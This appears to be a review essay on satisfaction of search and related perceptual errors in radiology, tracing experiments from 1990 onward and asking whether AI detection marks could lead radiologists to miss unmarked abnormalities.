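# Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness in radiology as precedents for the effects of AI marks

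## How radiologists miss things, and the question about AI marks

Satisfaction of search is the lower chance that a radiologist will report an abnormality when the same image contains another one. For example, a chest radiograph might show a dense, round nodule in the right lung and a faint patch of haze at the base of the left. A radiologist would probably report the haze if it were the only abnormality, but is more likely to leave it out after finding the nodule, even though the haze looks the same in both cases. Detection software could draw a box around the nodule before the radiologist sees the image. The question is whether that box would also make the radiologist more likely to leave out the haze, as finding the nodule does.

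Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) attribute up to a third of certain kinds of reading error to the effect in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of the research in radiology and psychology. Experimenters have found it in radiographs of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and in patients with multiple injuries. Readers detect the missed abnormalities at fairly high rates when nothing else is wrong in the image, as Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search*, so faintness alone does not explain the misses. Cognitive scientists, who reproduce the effect with letters and shapes on a screen, call it a subsequent search miss because the name implies no cause.

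*Why we still miss breast cancers*, an article for clinicians, describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense, spiky mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A CT scan to stage the disease then revealed a mass in the left breast, which was a second cancer. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they found a faint asymmetry on that side that had been missed on the first reading. One case cannot show that the first tumour caused radiologists to miss the second, since they might have missed the asymmetry anyway. Showing that requires experiments in which the same abnormality appears both alone and alongside another.

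### How a reader searches an image

Radiologists do much of their work at a glance. Kundel (2007), in *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*, recalled a friend asking why a certain radiologist so often had the diagnosis before the films were fully up on the lightbox. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine tested how much radiologists could see at a glance by showing ten of them chest films for a fifth of a second. The radiologists detected 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when viewing time was unlimited. In a later experiment, expert mammographers looked at the cancer within their first few eye movements on about half of the images, while most trainees did so on a fifth.

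Readers detect obvious abnormalities at a glance much more often than faint ones. In a 1988 experiment by Oestmann and colleagues, which Kundel also describes, readers who saw a film for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious lung cancers but only 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. So whether a reader detects the faint haze at the lung base depends heavily on what they do after the first impression.

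Radiologists have to move their eyes across an image because sharp vision covers only one or two degrees of visual angle, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026). On a screen 60 cm away, that is a patch one or two centimetres across. The gaze rests on one patch, jumps to another and rests again. Each rest is called a fixation, and the total time spent looking at a region is its dwell time. In 1972, Kundel and LaFollette recorded these eye movements on a chest film with a large opacity at the top of the right lung and a smaller one at the bottom of the left. A first-year medical student traced the border of the large opacity, spent a long time on the heart and never looked at the small opacity. A radiologist went quickly to the abnormalities, surveyed the rest of the film broadly and stopped.

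Radiologists must decide when to stop searching an image without knowing how many abnormalities it contains. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* notes that a radiologist who has found one tumour may have others still to find. A radiologist who has found nothing cannot be sure that the image is normal. Checking every part of every image would resolve this uncertainty, but radiologists do not have time to do so.

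### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used recordings of eye movements to sort misses into three kinds, and radiology still uses their scheme. In a search error, the eyes never land on or near the abnormality. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the example of a neuroradiologist whose gaze never reaches a stroke on a brain scan. In a recognition error, the eyes land on the abnormality, but too briefly to recognise it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the usual limit as about half a second. In a decision error, the reader looks at the abnormality for long enough but judges it normal or not worth reporting.

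Researchers have traditionally found the three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers in single flat images, whether of bone, breast or lung. A CT scan is a stack of slices that the reader scrolls through, and Wolfe saw signs that search errors make up a larger share of the misses there, perhaps because readers overestimate how much of the stack they have covered.

The scheme is useful because it connects a miss to a possible cause. A reader who stops too soon should leave parts of the image unvisited and so make search errors. If the reader's gaze rested on the haze for a full second, the search cannot have ended before it got there. It is less safe to infer from a search error that the reader stopped too soon. Adamo and colleagues suggest that a reader whose memory is occupied with a first find may take in less from peripheral vision, and then nothing draws the eyes to the second abnormality,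 however long the search goes on.

The line between recognition and decision errors is even weaker. It depends on a single cut-off in dwell time, and Adamo and colleagues object that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Half a second may be enough to recognise a dense nodule but far too little for faint haze. The cut-off would then class a failure to recognise the haze as a decision error.

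### Seeing less and reporting less

A reader may also see the haze just as well as before but be less willing to report it. In Kundel's example, a small, vague opacity in the lung of a 25-year-old may go unreported, while an identical one in a 65-year-old smoker prompts a work-up for lung cancer. The reader applies a different decision threshold in each case, meaning the amount of evidence they require before reporting an abnormality. Detection accuracy is how well a reader separates abnormal from normal, regardless of their willingness to report.

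A count of misses cannot distinguish a higher threshold for reporting from lower accuracy, so researchers also count false alarms. A reader who raises the threshold reports fewer real abnormalities but also raises fewer false alarms, while a reader whose accuracy has fallen misses more without that reduction in false alarms. Researchers usually show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of abnormal cases that a reader reports against the share of normal cases that the reader wrongly calls abnormal, from the strictest threshold to the most lenient. A change of threshold moves the reader along the curve, and a loss of accuracy moves the reader to a lower curve, so the area under the curve is used to measure accuracy.

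Which of these happened matters a good deal for preventing the next miss, because advice to search more thoroughly will not help a radiologist who saw the haze but did not report it.

### The satisfied reader

Satisfaction of search is named after its oldest explanation. Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 proposed that a radiologist who finds an abnormality becomes satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops looking. As Hollingworth and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, the radiologist's task is to tell abnormal images from normal ones, and finding one abnormality completes it. Tuddenham therefore recommended that radiologists search in a fixed order, for instance from left to right, and that trainees practise with an automatic scanning device until the order became a habit.

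Such a reader is not necessarily careless. Wolfe compares the search to picking blueberries, where the best policy is to leave a bush once its yield drops below the average for the field, even though some berries remain. A radiologist with a long list of cases may be following much the same rule, which is a bad one when what remains to be found is a tumour.

Nobody tested the idea for about thirty years, and the first experiments, around 1990, cast doubt on it. Two other explanations then joined it. The three definitions are short:

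- Early termination means ending the search sooner after a first find than one would have without it.
- Perceptual set is a bias, after a first find, towards things that resemble it, so that a reader who has just found a nodule looks for more nodules and passes over haze.
- Resource depletion is the hypothesis that a found target occupies attention or memory that the reader needs to detect the next one.

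More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In their review, Adamo and colleagues conclude that each has some support and that none accounts for all the findings. Early termination should be detectable in how long readers search. If perceptual set is involved, readers should miss a second abnormality more often when it is unlike the first. Resource depletion is harder to test because, as Adamo and colleagues complain, it doesn't specify why a first find should keep using up attention after the reader has dealt with it.

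### What an AI mark is, and when it appears

An AI mark is a symbol or outline that software places on an image over a suspected abnormality. Older papers call the mark a prompt or cue and the software computer-aided detection (CAD). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such products for sale, defines them in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as systems intended to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. *The message matters* describes the mark on a mammogram as a conspicuous cue laid over the breast tissue. A mark may be a circle or a contour, solid or dashed. The FDA says that its shape, its distance from the abnormality and the number of marks can all affect how well a clinician performs.

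Many of these programs look for only one kind of abnormality. A nodule detector leaves a broken rib unmarked by design, and any program will sometimes fail to mark a lesion of the kind it does look for. Both cases produce an unmarked lesion, a real abnormality on which the software placed no mark, and the worry about marks concerns these lesions. A second box on the haze might well keep a radiologist from missing it. For that reason, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of AI in breast imaging, suggests that AI could counteract satisfaction of search by flagging secondary findings.

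The timing of the marks also varies. A second-reader display shows them only after the radiologist has read the image unaided, while a concurrent display makes them available from the start. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, radiologists read each examination first without marks and then with them. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, the second-reader order preserves the radiologist's habitual search, whereas concurrent marks may change it from the beginning.

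A mark that appears after the unaided reading cannot cut that reading short, although a radiologist who knows that marks are coming might read less carefully. This fits earlier experiments, cited in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, in which the harm from relying too heavily on marks was particularly strong when they were present from the start. However, Conti and colleagues credit concurrent display with shorter reading times, and say that second-reader display can lengthen the reading and add false positives.

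### Three routes from a mark to a miss

If a radiologist reads the film with the box around the nodule and misses the haze, the box may have ended the search. Conti and colleagues describe a theoretical case in mammography. The software flags a spiky lesion where an earlier ultrasound had also found one. The radiologist agrees, feels that the main finding is settled and stops searching, missing a small cluster of suspicious calcifications in the other breast. The box can have this effect even when it is wrong, and detection software does produce false marks. Hollingworth and colleagues observe that satisfaction of search is especially dangerous when the first finding is a false positive and the missed abnormality is malignant.

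The box may instead have drawn attention away from the rest of the image without shortening the search, so that the radiologist spent more of the same viewing time in and around the box. In a possible parallel from before AI, Franken and colleagues compared plain radiographs with images in which an injected dye made some areas stand out, and found more satisfaction of search with the dye. They speculated that the bright areas held readers' attention and left abnormalities in the duller areas unexplored. Attention to one task can also make expert readers overlook large, unexpected objects in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

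Or the lack of a box on the left lung may have reassured the radiologist. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, including when the machine marks nothing. It can happen even when there are no marks anywhere in the image. In another example from Conti and colleagues, a radiologist in a busy session sees that the software has flagged nothing, signs the report as negative and misses a small mass. Conti and colleagues list automation bias among the effects of AI for which there is already evidence.

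A nodule that a radiologist finds unaided could also end the search or draw attention away, but it could not reassure in this way, because it carries no information about the other lung. A single box does carry some if the radiologist believes that the software has examined the whole film. A rise in missed lesions when radiologists use software is therefore not enough to show that a mark acts like a found abnormality. A better test compares two films that both went through the software, one with a box on the nodule and one with no box at all. If readers miss the unmarked haze equally often on both, the box is not causing the misses. What the radiologist knows about the program also matters. A nodule detector does not look for fractures, so the absence of a mark on the ribs is no reason to think they are intact. If a boxed nodule makes a reader who knows this miss a fracture, reassurance is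 an unlikely explanation.

Product labels already warn against this. The FDA's companion guidance on applications to market the software gives makers a model warning that users should not rely solely on the output but should "perform a full systematic review and interpretation of the entire patient dataset". A radiologist who follows this instruction by looking everywhere is less likely to make a search error. The instruction does much less to help when the radiologist looks at an abnormality but fails to recognise it.

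## The added-nodule experiments of 1990 and 1991

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues at the University of Iowa ran the first laboratory test of satisfaction of search, which they reported in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They collected chest radiographs that contained a real ("native") abnormality and made a second version of each with a simulated lung nodule added elsewhere in the image. Readers interpreted both versions, and the researchers compared how well readers detected the native abnormality with and without the added nodule.

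Readers were scored only on their responses to the native abnormality, whether or not they reported the added nodule. If the native abnormality were the haze at the lung base from the earlier example, the experiment would measure how well readers detect that haze with and without a nodule in the other lung.

The experimenters used nodules because, as Adamo and colleagues explain, they were among the few chest abnormalities that could be simulated realistically. Some of the simulated nodules may have had sharper edges than real ones, which would have made them easier to find. This did not make the comparison unfair, because nobody's score depended on finding the nodule, but a very conspicuous nodule might affect the reader more or less than a typical real one.

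### Why the films come in identical pairs

Researchers cannot easily tell from hospital records whether one abnormality causes readers to miss another. Health Imaging's *3 factors that lead to missed injuries in multi-trauma CT patients* describes research by Nathan Banaste and colleagues in France. Patients over 30 with severe injuries in more than two parts of the body were more likely than others to have an injury missed on the first CT scan. Satisfaction of search might explain this, but badly injured patients also have more injuries to miss, some of those injuries may be slight, and the radiologist may be working in a hurry.

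Film pairs that are identical except for the added nodule remove these differences. Both films show the same patient and the same native abnormality, so the abnormality is equally faint on both. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, so it could not cover it. If readers detect the native abnormality less well when the nodule is present, the reason cannot simply be that it was harder to see than abnormalities in other patients.

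The experimenters compared the ROC curves for films with and without the nodule to distinguish lower detection accuracy from a higher decision threshold. Studies of this kind plot the curves from readers' confidence ratings, with each confidence level supplying one point.

### The fall in accuracy

Readers detected the native abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present. Berbaum and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve and by de, an index related to d′ that expresses how far apart normal and abnormal cases lie in the reader's judgement. Averaged over the individual readers, both fell significantly (t = 2.364, p = 0.025 for the area and t = 2.648, p = 0.017 for de). When the experimenters pooled all the readers' responses into one curve, the fall was still significant for de (t = 1.934, p = 0.047) but not for the area (t = 1.573, p = 0.080).

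These figures fit a one-sided test on eight readers. A one-sided test checks only for a change in the predicted direction, here a fall in accuracy, and ignores a possible rise. A two-sided test would double the p values, raising even the smallest of the four to about 0.03. On its own, the 1990 experiment is therefore good but not overwhelming evidence.

In a second experiment, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten readers (*Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, 1991). Their analysis of data from both experiments again showed a significant loss of accuracy. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues later reanalysed early data of this kind and found that readers had also raised their decision thresholds (*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, 2015).

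### How long the readers searched

Berbaum and colleagues ran the 1991 experiment mainly to find out when the misses happened. They recorded when readers found the nodule, found the native abnormality, reported something that was not there, and finished with the film. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25 seconds, and made their false reports at 33 seconds.

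Readers took the same time to find the nodule whether or not the film also had a native abnormality. Adding the nodule did not change how long they took to find the native abnormality. They spent the same total time on films with two abnormalities, one or none.

This was a serious problem for the idea of early termination. If finding the nodule satisfied readers, they should have finished with the film soon after the 18-second mark. But the typical reading lasted another 28 seconds, longer than it had taken to find the nodule. Adamo and colleagues add that satisfied readers should finish fastest on films with two abnormalities and slowest on films with none. This is because a reader should come across one of two abnormalities sooner than a single one. Neither difference appeared, although readers were still missing native abnormalities on the films with nodules.

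Many researchers considered the question settled. Wolfe wrote in 2016 that Berbaum's work had shown the early-stopping explanation to be incorrect, though the name "satisfaction of search" had stuck. He added that stopping too soon did seem to contribute to some errors. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect in chest radiography* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) supported the same conclusion with eye tracking, finding that readers looked at the native abnormalities for as long with a nodule present as without one.

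The 1991 paper's conclusion was less sweeping than its reputation. Berbaum and colleagues related the effect to "perceptual capture and strategic halting of search", meaning that finding an abnormality might hold the reader's attention, but the reader might also decide to stop searching. They also reported that interrupting the search to record when readers found each abnormality lowered accuracy, so the readers they timed were not searching quite as they normally would.

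### What equal totals can hide

The argument from total time has a gap, because the total includes the time a reader spends examining the nodule and deciding what it is. Suppose a reader spends 46 seconds on each version of a film, and 10 of those seconds go to the nodule when it is present. The reader then has 36 seconds for the rest of the film, 10 fewer than when there is no nodule, even though the total times are equal.

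Berbaum's group later found something similar with chest CT. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule than on the same slices without it, but 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. The total did not differ significantly. This shift is easy to detect in CT because the experimenter can time each part of the stack separately, whereas total reading time on a single flat film cannot be divided this way. Most of the readers in the CT experiment were still in training, however, and more experienced radiologists may divide their time differently.

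The average reading time could also barely change even if readers ended a few searches early. If they stopped 20 seconds early on one film in ten, the average would fall by only 2 seconds, which an experiment with ten readers could easily fail to detect. Readers found the native abnormalities as quickly with the nodule as without it, but this is weak evidence against early stopping because those times exclude the films that matter most, the ones on which readers missed the abnormalities.

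The timing results are strong evidence against the simplest version of early termination, in which a reader stops searching soon after finding something. They are much weaker evidence against a version in which the reader keeps searching but spends less time on the rest of the film than they otherwise would have.

### Whether the nodule has to be found first

All three explanations of satisfaction of search describe what happens after a reader finds something. The Iowa design, however, compares films with a nodule to films without one, and does not require the reader to find the nodule first, or at all. Adamo and colleagues point out that the scoring does not account for the order in which readers detect the two abnormalities.

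In the 1991 experiment, readers found the nodule seven seconds earlier than the native abnormality on average, so the expected order, nodule first, was probably more common. But some readers may have found the native abnormality first on some films, and others may have overlooked the nodule. A nodule might also affect a reader who never reports it, for instance by drawing the eyes to its side of the chest. A fall in accuracy therefore shows an effect of adding the nodule, which may not depend on the reader finding it.

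Counting only the films on which the reader found the nodule first would address this problem, but it would also exaggerate the effect, as cognitive scientists discovered after adopting a similar rule in their own experiments. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so if a reader finds the haze before the nodule, the haze on that film was probably easy to see. Excluding those films leaves the ones with harder haze, and comparing them with all the films that have no nodule makes the nodule look more harmful than it is. The Iowa group avoided this bias by ignoring the order, but as a result they could not tell exactly what had caused the misses.

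### Fractures in injured patients

The effect also appears when the two abnormalities are on different films. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) simulated 65 trauma patients, assembling each series from radiographs of several real people that looked as if they belonged to one person. In 46 of these patients, one radiograph showed a subtle fracture, the target. In one condition, the other radiographs showed no fracture. In the second, the experimenters replaced one of these normal radiographs with a radiograph showing an additional fracture.

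Readers were significantly less accurate at detecting the target fracture when they had reported the additional one. Because the additional fracture was on a separate radiograph, it could not have hidden the target or cluttered the image around it. The analysis also addresses more directly how finding one fracture affects detection of another, because it concerns cases in which readers had reported the additional fracture. However, it does not establish which fracture they noticed first.

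Unexpectedly, minor added injuries seem to interfere more with the detection of subtle fractures than serious ones do. When experimenters added minor limb fractures, 12 readers detected substantially fewer of the subtle test fractures. When they added serious fractures of the neck and pelvis, usually shown on CT, neither a second group of 12 radiology readers nor a group of 17 orthopaedic readers showed a similar loss. In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures may not be induced*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012) tested 24 readers on 70 simulated patients, with and without major injuries. Major injuries again did not appear to produce the effect.

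This result fits poorly with the original idea of satisfaction. A broken neck is much stronger evidence that a patient is seriously hurt than a cracked finger is, so finding one should give a reader more reason to stop looking. A grave injury may put readers on the alert for others, but these experiments measured detection and did not test why the serious fractures didn't reduce detection of other injuries. They do show that finding one abnormality does not always impair the search for others.

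### How common the errors are in practice

The experiments show that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs in hospitals, because the experimenters decided how many films would contain two abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors. That estimate comes from a 1997 article by Anbari and West on missed diagnoses in radiographs of the cervical spine after trauma, so there is no good reason to apply it to chest films or mammograms.

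Broader reviews of errors are poorly suited to isolating this cause. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed the charts of patients whose diagnoses had been delayed by errors in reading images. According to AuntMinnie's news report *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, they collected 656 such examinations between July 2002 and January 2010 and counted 1,279 errors. In 196 cases, or 30%, radiologists also failed to recognise the diagnosis on a later examination. Kim and Mansfield sorted the errors into familiar types, including complacency and insufficient knowledge. A reviewer who attributes a miss to satisfaction of search in this way is judging in hindsight, because the chart does not include a second version of the film without the first abnormality.

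Even the overall rate of misses is uncertain. Health Imaging quotes published rates of missed injuries in patients with multiple trauma that range from 3.5% to 71.4%. It is harder still to estimate what share of the missed injuries would have been found if each had been the patient's only injury, and no reliable figure exists for radiology as a whole.

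## Whether the missed abnormalities had been looked at

Reading times do not show where a reader looked, so the equal times in the 1991 experiment could not establish whether readers had looked at the native abnormalities they missed. From 1995 onwards, researchers recorded radiologists' eye movements to find out.

### Faint nodules beside obvious disease

Samuel, Kundel, Nodine and Toto tracked the eyes of eight radiologists for *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995) as they read chest images containing simulated nodules and native abnormalities, for up to 30 seconds each. The radiologists detected nodules less well when the film also had a native abnormality (p < 0.005). Adding a nodule did not reduce detection of native abnormalities, although it had done so in the Iowa experiments. Samuel and colleagues concluded that satisfaction of search affects the detection of subtle abnormalities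 but not obvious ones, because an obvious abnormality captures attention and makes the reader less vigilant.

According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists in this experiment had looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed, so search errors account for only about one miss in ten.

How long radiologists looked at a missed nodule depended on what else was in the film. If the film was otherwise normal, they had usually gazed at the nodule for a long time before dismissing it, but if it also showed a native abnormality, they had usually looked at the nodule only briefly. Misses after a short look count as recognition errors, and Adamo and colleagues report a 20% increase in these on films with more than one abnormality.

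The 30-second limit makes some of these results hard to interpret. Readers in the 1991 experiment typically took 46 seconds, and Samuel's radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of their readings. They spent less time on films with two abnormalities than on films with one, as expected if they ended their searches early. But that difference comes only from the fewer than 20% of readings that the radiologists chose to end.

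The 30-second limit might also explain the shorter looks, because radiologists who have spent part of that time on an obvious mass may hurry past a nodule they would have looked at for longer on a film without the mass. The limit casts less doubt on the 90% figure. It should leave more of the film unseen, yet the radiologists' eyes still reached nearly all the nodules they missed.

### Equal time on the abnormality

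In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum's group in Iowa asked whether an added nodule reduces the time readers spend looking at a native abnormality. They tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists reading ten chest films, each shown once with an added nodule and once without. Nine of the films had a native abnormality. As before, the radiologists reported fewer native abnormalities when the nodule was present.

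Radiologists did not look any less at the abnormalities they missed when the film contained a nodule. Those who missed the native abnormality on films with a nodule had gazed at it for 9.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds before reporting for those who detected it on films without a nodule. In a separate comparison of missed abnormalities only, the average gaze was 7.80 seconds with a nodule and 7.45 seconds without.

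Nine films are a small sample, and an average gaze time of nearly eight seconds could include a few misses in which the reader never looked at the abnormality. Even so, the average was the same for misses as for detections, so too little looking is unlikely to explain the effect.

Samuel found that readers looked at a missed nodule for less time when the film had an abnormality elsewhere, whereas Berbaum's group found no such change for missed native abnormalities. The time limit in Samuel's experiment may explain the difference, or small nodules may be easier to hurry past than the more varied native abnormalities in the Iowa study. But in both experiments the readers had usually looked at what they missed. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, Kundel and Nodine came to believe that satisfaction of search is mainly a failure of recognition, and that early stopping and other scanning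 faults matter less.

In *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries*, Berbaum (2001) tracked the gaze of ten radiologists as they read series of radiographs from ten simulated patients. The first radiograph in a series either showed a fracture or did not, and a later one contained a subtle test fracture. After seeing a fracture on the first radiograph, the radiologists spent less time searching the later ones, as early termination predicts. But the gaze records showed that faulty scanning did not cause them to miss the test fractures, because they had looked at the ones they missed. The shorter search may still have given them less time to recognise what they were looking at.

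In the trauma study, major first fractures reduced detection of the test fractures, but minor ones, in which the broken bone had not shifted, did not. Berbaum's group later found the reverse with more readers and more patients. It therefore remains unclear how severity affects detection and how far the gaze findings from ten radiologists apply to trauma reading in general.

### How long a look has to last

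A gaze of seven to nine seconds is many times longer than the usual cut-off between recognition and decision errors, so Kundel's scheme, taken literally, would class the typical miss in the 1998 experiment as a decision error. Under the same scheme, Samuel's experiment found an increase in recognition errors instead. The reliability of either label depends on the cut-off.

Kundel and Nodine developed a way to classify missed lung nodules on chest films as search, recognition or decision errors. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, and they drew the line between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of gaze. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Other researchers have put the line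 at one second, which changes a miss with a gaze of 800 milliseconds from a decision error to a recognition error even though the reader's behavior is the same.

The distance matters as well as the time. A nodule 2.8 degrees from the centre of gaze lies outside the area of sharp vision, so a reader can be counted as having looked at a nodule without ever seeing it sharply. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, gives one degree as the typical radius for measuring dwell time, but also reports that readers can detect lesions on a chest film up to about five degrees from where they are looking. A circle with a radius of 2.8 degrees has nearly eight times the area of a one-degree circle. A larger circle moves more misses out of the search category, so any figure like Samuel's 90% depends partly on the radius chosen.

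A single cut-off is also applied to very different abnormalities. In the chest X-ray studies covered by that review of lung cancer detection, dwell times ranged from 0.32 to 3.80 seconds. The average gaze on missed abnormalities in the 1998 experiment lasted about twice as long as the top of that range. The Iowa films contained various native abnormalities, and some may have been larger than a nodule or harder to tell from normal anatomy.

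The mix of errors seems to vary with the abnormality, even within one type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast. Readers' misses of tiny calcifications were split about equally between search and recognition errors, while their misses of masses were mostly recognition errors. So a finding about why radiologists overlook nodules beside other disease may not hold for haze or fractures.

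A more basic problem is the assumption that a long look means a conscious judgement. A radiologist may keep looking at the lung base because something there seems odd, without working out what it is. Researchers commonly treat a longer dwell time as a sign of lower confidence, which is as consistent with this uncertainty as with a considered rejection. In *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues found that radiologists' eye movements and pupils changed when they looked directly at nodules on chest CT that they failed to recognise or even consider. Their visual systems had detected the nodules without their awareness. If such detection can also prolong a look, a long dwell time may come from a failure of recognition.

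### Readers who thought aloud

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, tried to avoid the cut-off by asking readers what they were attending to. Twenty readers viewed 58 chest radiographs, each with and without an added nodule. Half of the radiographs had native abnormalities. While they searched, the readers described aloud the regions they were considering and any features that looked suspicious. Separately, they listed the abnormalities they would put in a radiology report.

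The two accounts together can show at what stage a miss occurred. Suppose a reader mentions haze at the left lung base as suspicious but leaves it out of the report. The reader must have noticed the haze, so this is a decision error. If the reader describes checking the left lung base but mentions nothing unusual there, they more likely failed to recognise the haze. Neither inference requires an assumption about how long recognition takes.

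Judged this way, the misses caused by the nodule were mainly failures of recognition. Adamo and colleagues note that the proportion of decision errors was lower than a single dwell-time cut-off had suggested. Readers in earlier experiments had probably looked at some abnormalities for a long time without recognizing them.

Speaking aloud also changed the result that the experiment was meant to explain, as the area under the ROC curve for native abnormalities no longer fell when the nodule was present. Berbaum and colleagues did find a smaller effect when they counted the abnormalities that a reader missed in one version of a film but not in the other. They suggested that describing the search had protected readers by making them more deliberate and systematic.

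This limits what the spoken reports can show about ordinary reading. The researchers could classify only the misses that remained, and the ones that speaking prevented may have been of a different kind. For example, if talking through the film made readers visit regions they would otherwise have skipped, it would have removed search errors but not recognition errors. A reader who never mentioned the haze might also have noticed it and instantly dismissed it, and the researchers would then count a quick decision as a failure of recognition. The 2000 experiment is good evidence that classifying misses by dwell time overstates decision errors, but it gives no reliable figure for how the errors divide in normal, silent reading.

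### Contrast studies of the abdomen

In contrast studies of the abdomen, the eye-tracking evidence points to faulty search. Radiologists often use these studies, in which a contrast material makes organs such as the bowel stand out on an X-ray. The film also shows bones and other structures outside the bowel, which may have abnormalities that are visible without contrast. Franken, Berbaum and colleagues (1994), in *Satisfaction of Search in the Detection of Plain-Film Abnormalities*, found that readers missed more of these abnormalities on contrast studies than on plain films, which are taken without contrast, and suspected that the bright areas held the readers' attention. Another possibility was that readers looked at these abnormalities but gave them less weight.

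Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, used eye tracking to choose between these explanations. They recorded the gaze of ten radiologists as they read plain films and contrast studies of the patients for whom contrast had produced the largest drop in reported abnormalities in an earlier detection experiment. On the contrast studies, the radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the regions without contrast than they spent on the same regions of the plain films. They missed abnormalities on the contrast studies mainly because of faulty scanning, whereas their misses on the plain films were mainly failures of recognition and decision.

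Adamo and colleagues write that search errors contribute little to the misses in chest and abdominal images. This fits the chest experiments but not the contrast studies, where search errors were the main kind of error.

Selecting the cases with the largest drop was a sensible way to study the cause, since there would be plenty of misses to examine. But because of that selection, we cannot tell from the experiment how often contrast narrows the search in an ordinary list of patients. Less time on the rest of the film could mean either that readers spent longer on the contrast or that they ended the whole search sooner.

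Contrast material resembles an AI mark more closely than an added nodule does. A reader has to find a nodule and judge it abnormal, whereas contrast is visible at once. It makes part of the image easier to see, and that part may be healthy. A box that software draws before the radiologist starts reading is also visible at once, directs attention to one place and may surround normal tissue. If contrast can keep readers from looking at the rest of the film even when they have found no disease, a box might do so too.

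The comparison between contrast studies and AI marks has limits. A length of bowel filled with contrast takes up much more of the film than a box around a nodule and gives the radiologist much more to examine. The examination also comes with a clinical question about the organ that the contrast outlines, so a radiologist may regard the bones as someone else's responsibility. Contrast also changes the image itself, so a plain film and a contrast study of the same patient are less closely matched than the pairs of chest films in the Iowa experiments. A small box leaves the image outside its outline unchanged and comes with no such clinical question, so it may narrow the search much less.

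### Changing the order of report and adding a checklist

If contrast draws readers away from the rest of the film, one possible remedy is to have them read the rest first. In a 2005 trial, Berbaum's group tested whether the order of report could prevent these misses. *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018), a handbook chapter, lists the trial among the research on the effect. Whether or not a changed order helps in contrast studies, it is hard to apply to an ordinary chest film, because nobody knows beforehand where the distracting nodule will be. Detection software makes it possible again, because a second-reader display lets the radiologist read the unmarked regions before any box appears.

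A checklist is a more general remedy. It also tests the explanation, because a list that directs readers to every part of the film should be far better at preventing search errors than failures of recognition. The same reasoning applies to showing radiologists a record of their own gaze. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that the case for such feedback assumes readers miss findings because they do not look at them, which is only one of the reasons.

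Speaking aloud might have protected readers by giving them an informal checklist, so Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested a formal one in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* They gave it to 20 radiologists who had not taken part in the earlier experiments. According to *A checklist*, AuntMinnie's news report on the trial, the list began with an overall impression of the film and then moved to the lungs. Its order followed the search patterns most common among the readers who had thought aloud. The radiologists read 57 films, 30 of which had native abnormalities, with and without an added nodule.

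The nodule produced no measurable loss of accuracy with the checklist, but accuracy was low whether or not the nodule was there. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.68 with the checklist, against 0.75 for the readers who had described their search aloud while reading the same set of films (p < 0.001). Readers who do badly on films without a nodule have less accuracy to lose when one appears. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the results did not justify recommending a checklist to counter satisfaction of search.

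Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming, and only half would consider using one. Those who would were less accurate than those who would not (0.64 against 0.71) and showed a larger satisfaction of search effect. The checklist may have done more harm to readers who followed it faithfully, or weaker readers may have been more willing to accept help. Berbaum and colleagues suspected that imposing an order disrupts a reader's own way of searching, while having the reader describe the search aloud does not.

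The trial was not a clean test of whether readers skip parts of the film. It compared two groups of readers in separate experiments, and neither group read in the ordinary way, silently and without a list. AuntMinnie also reports that the radiologists were told to inspect each film until they found an abnormality or were certain there was none. An instruction worded that way might encourage a reader to stop at the first abnormality.

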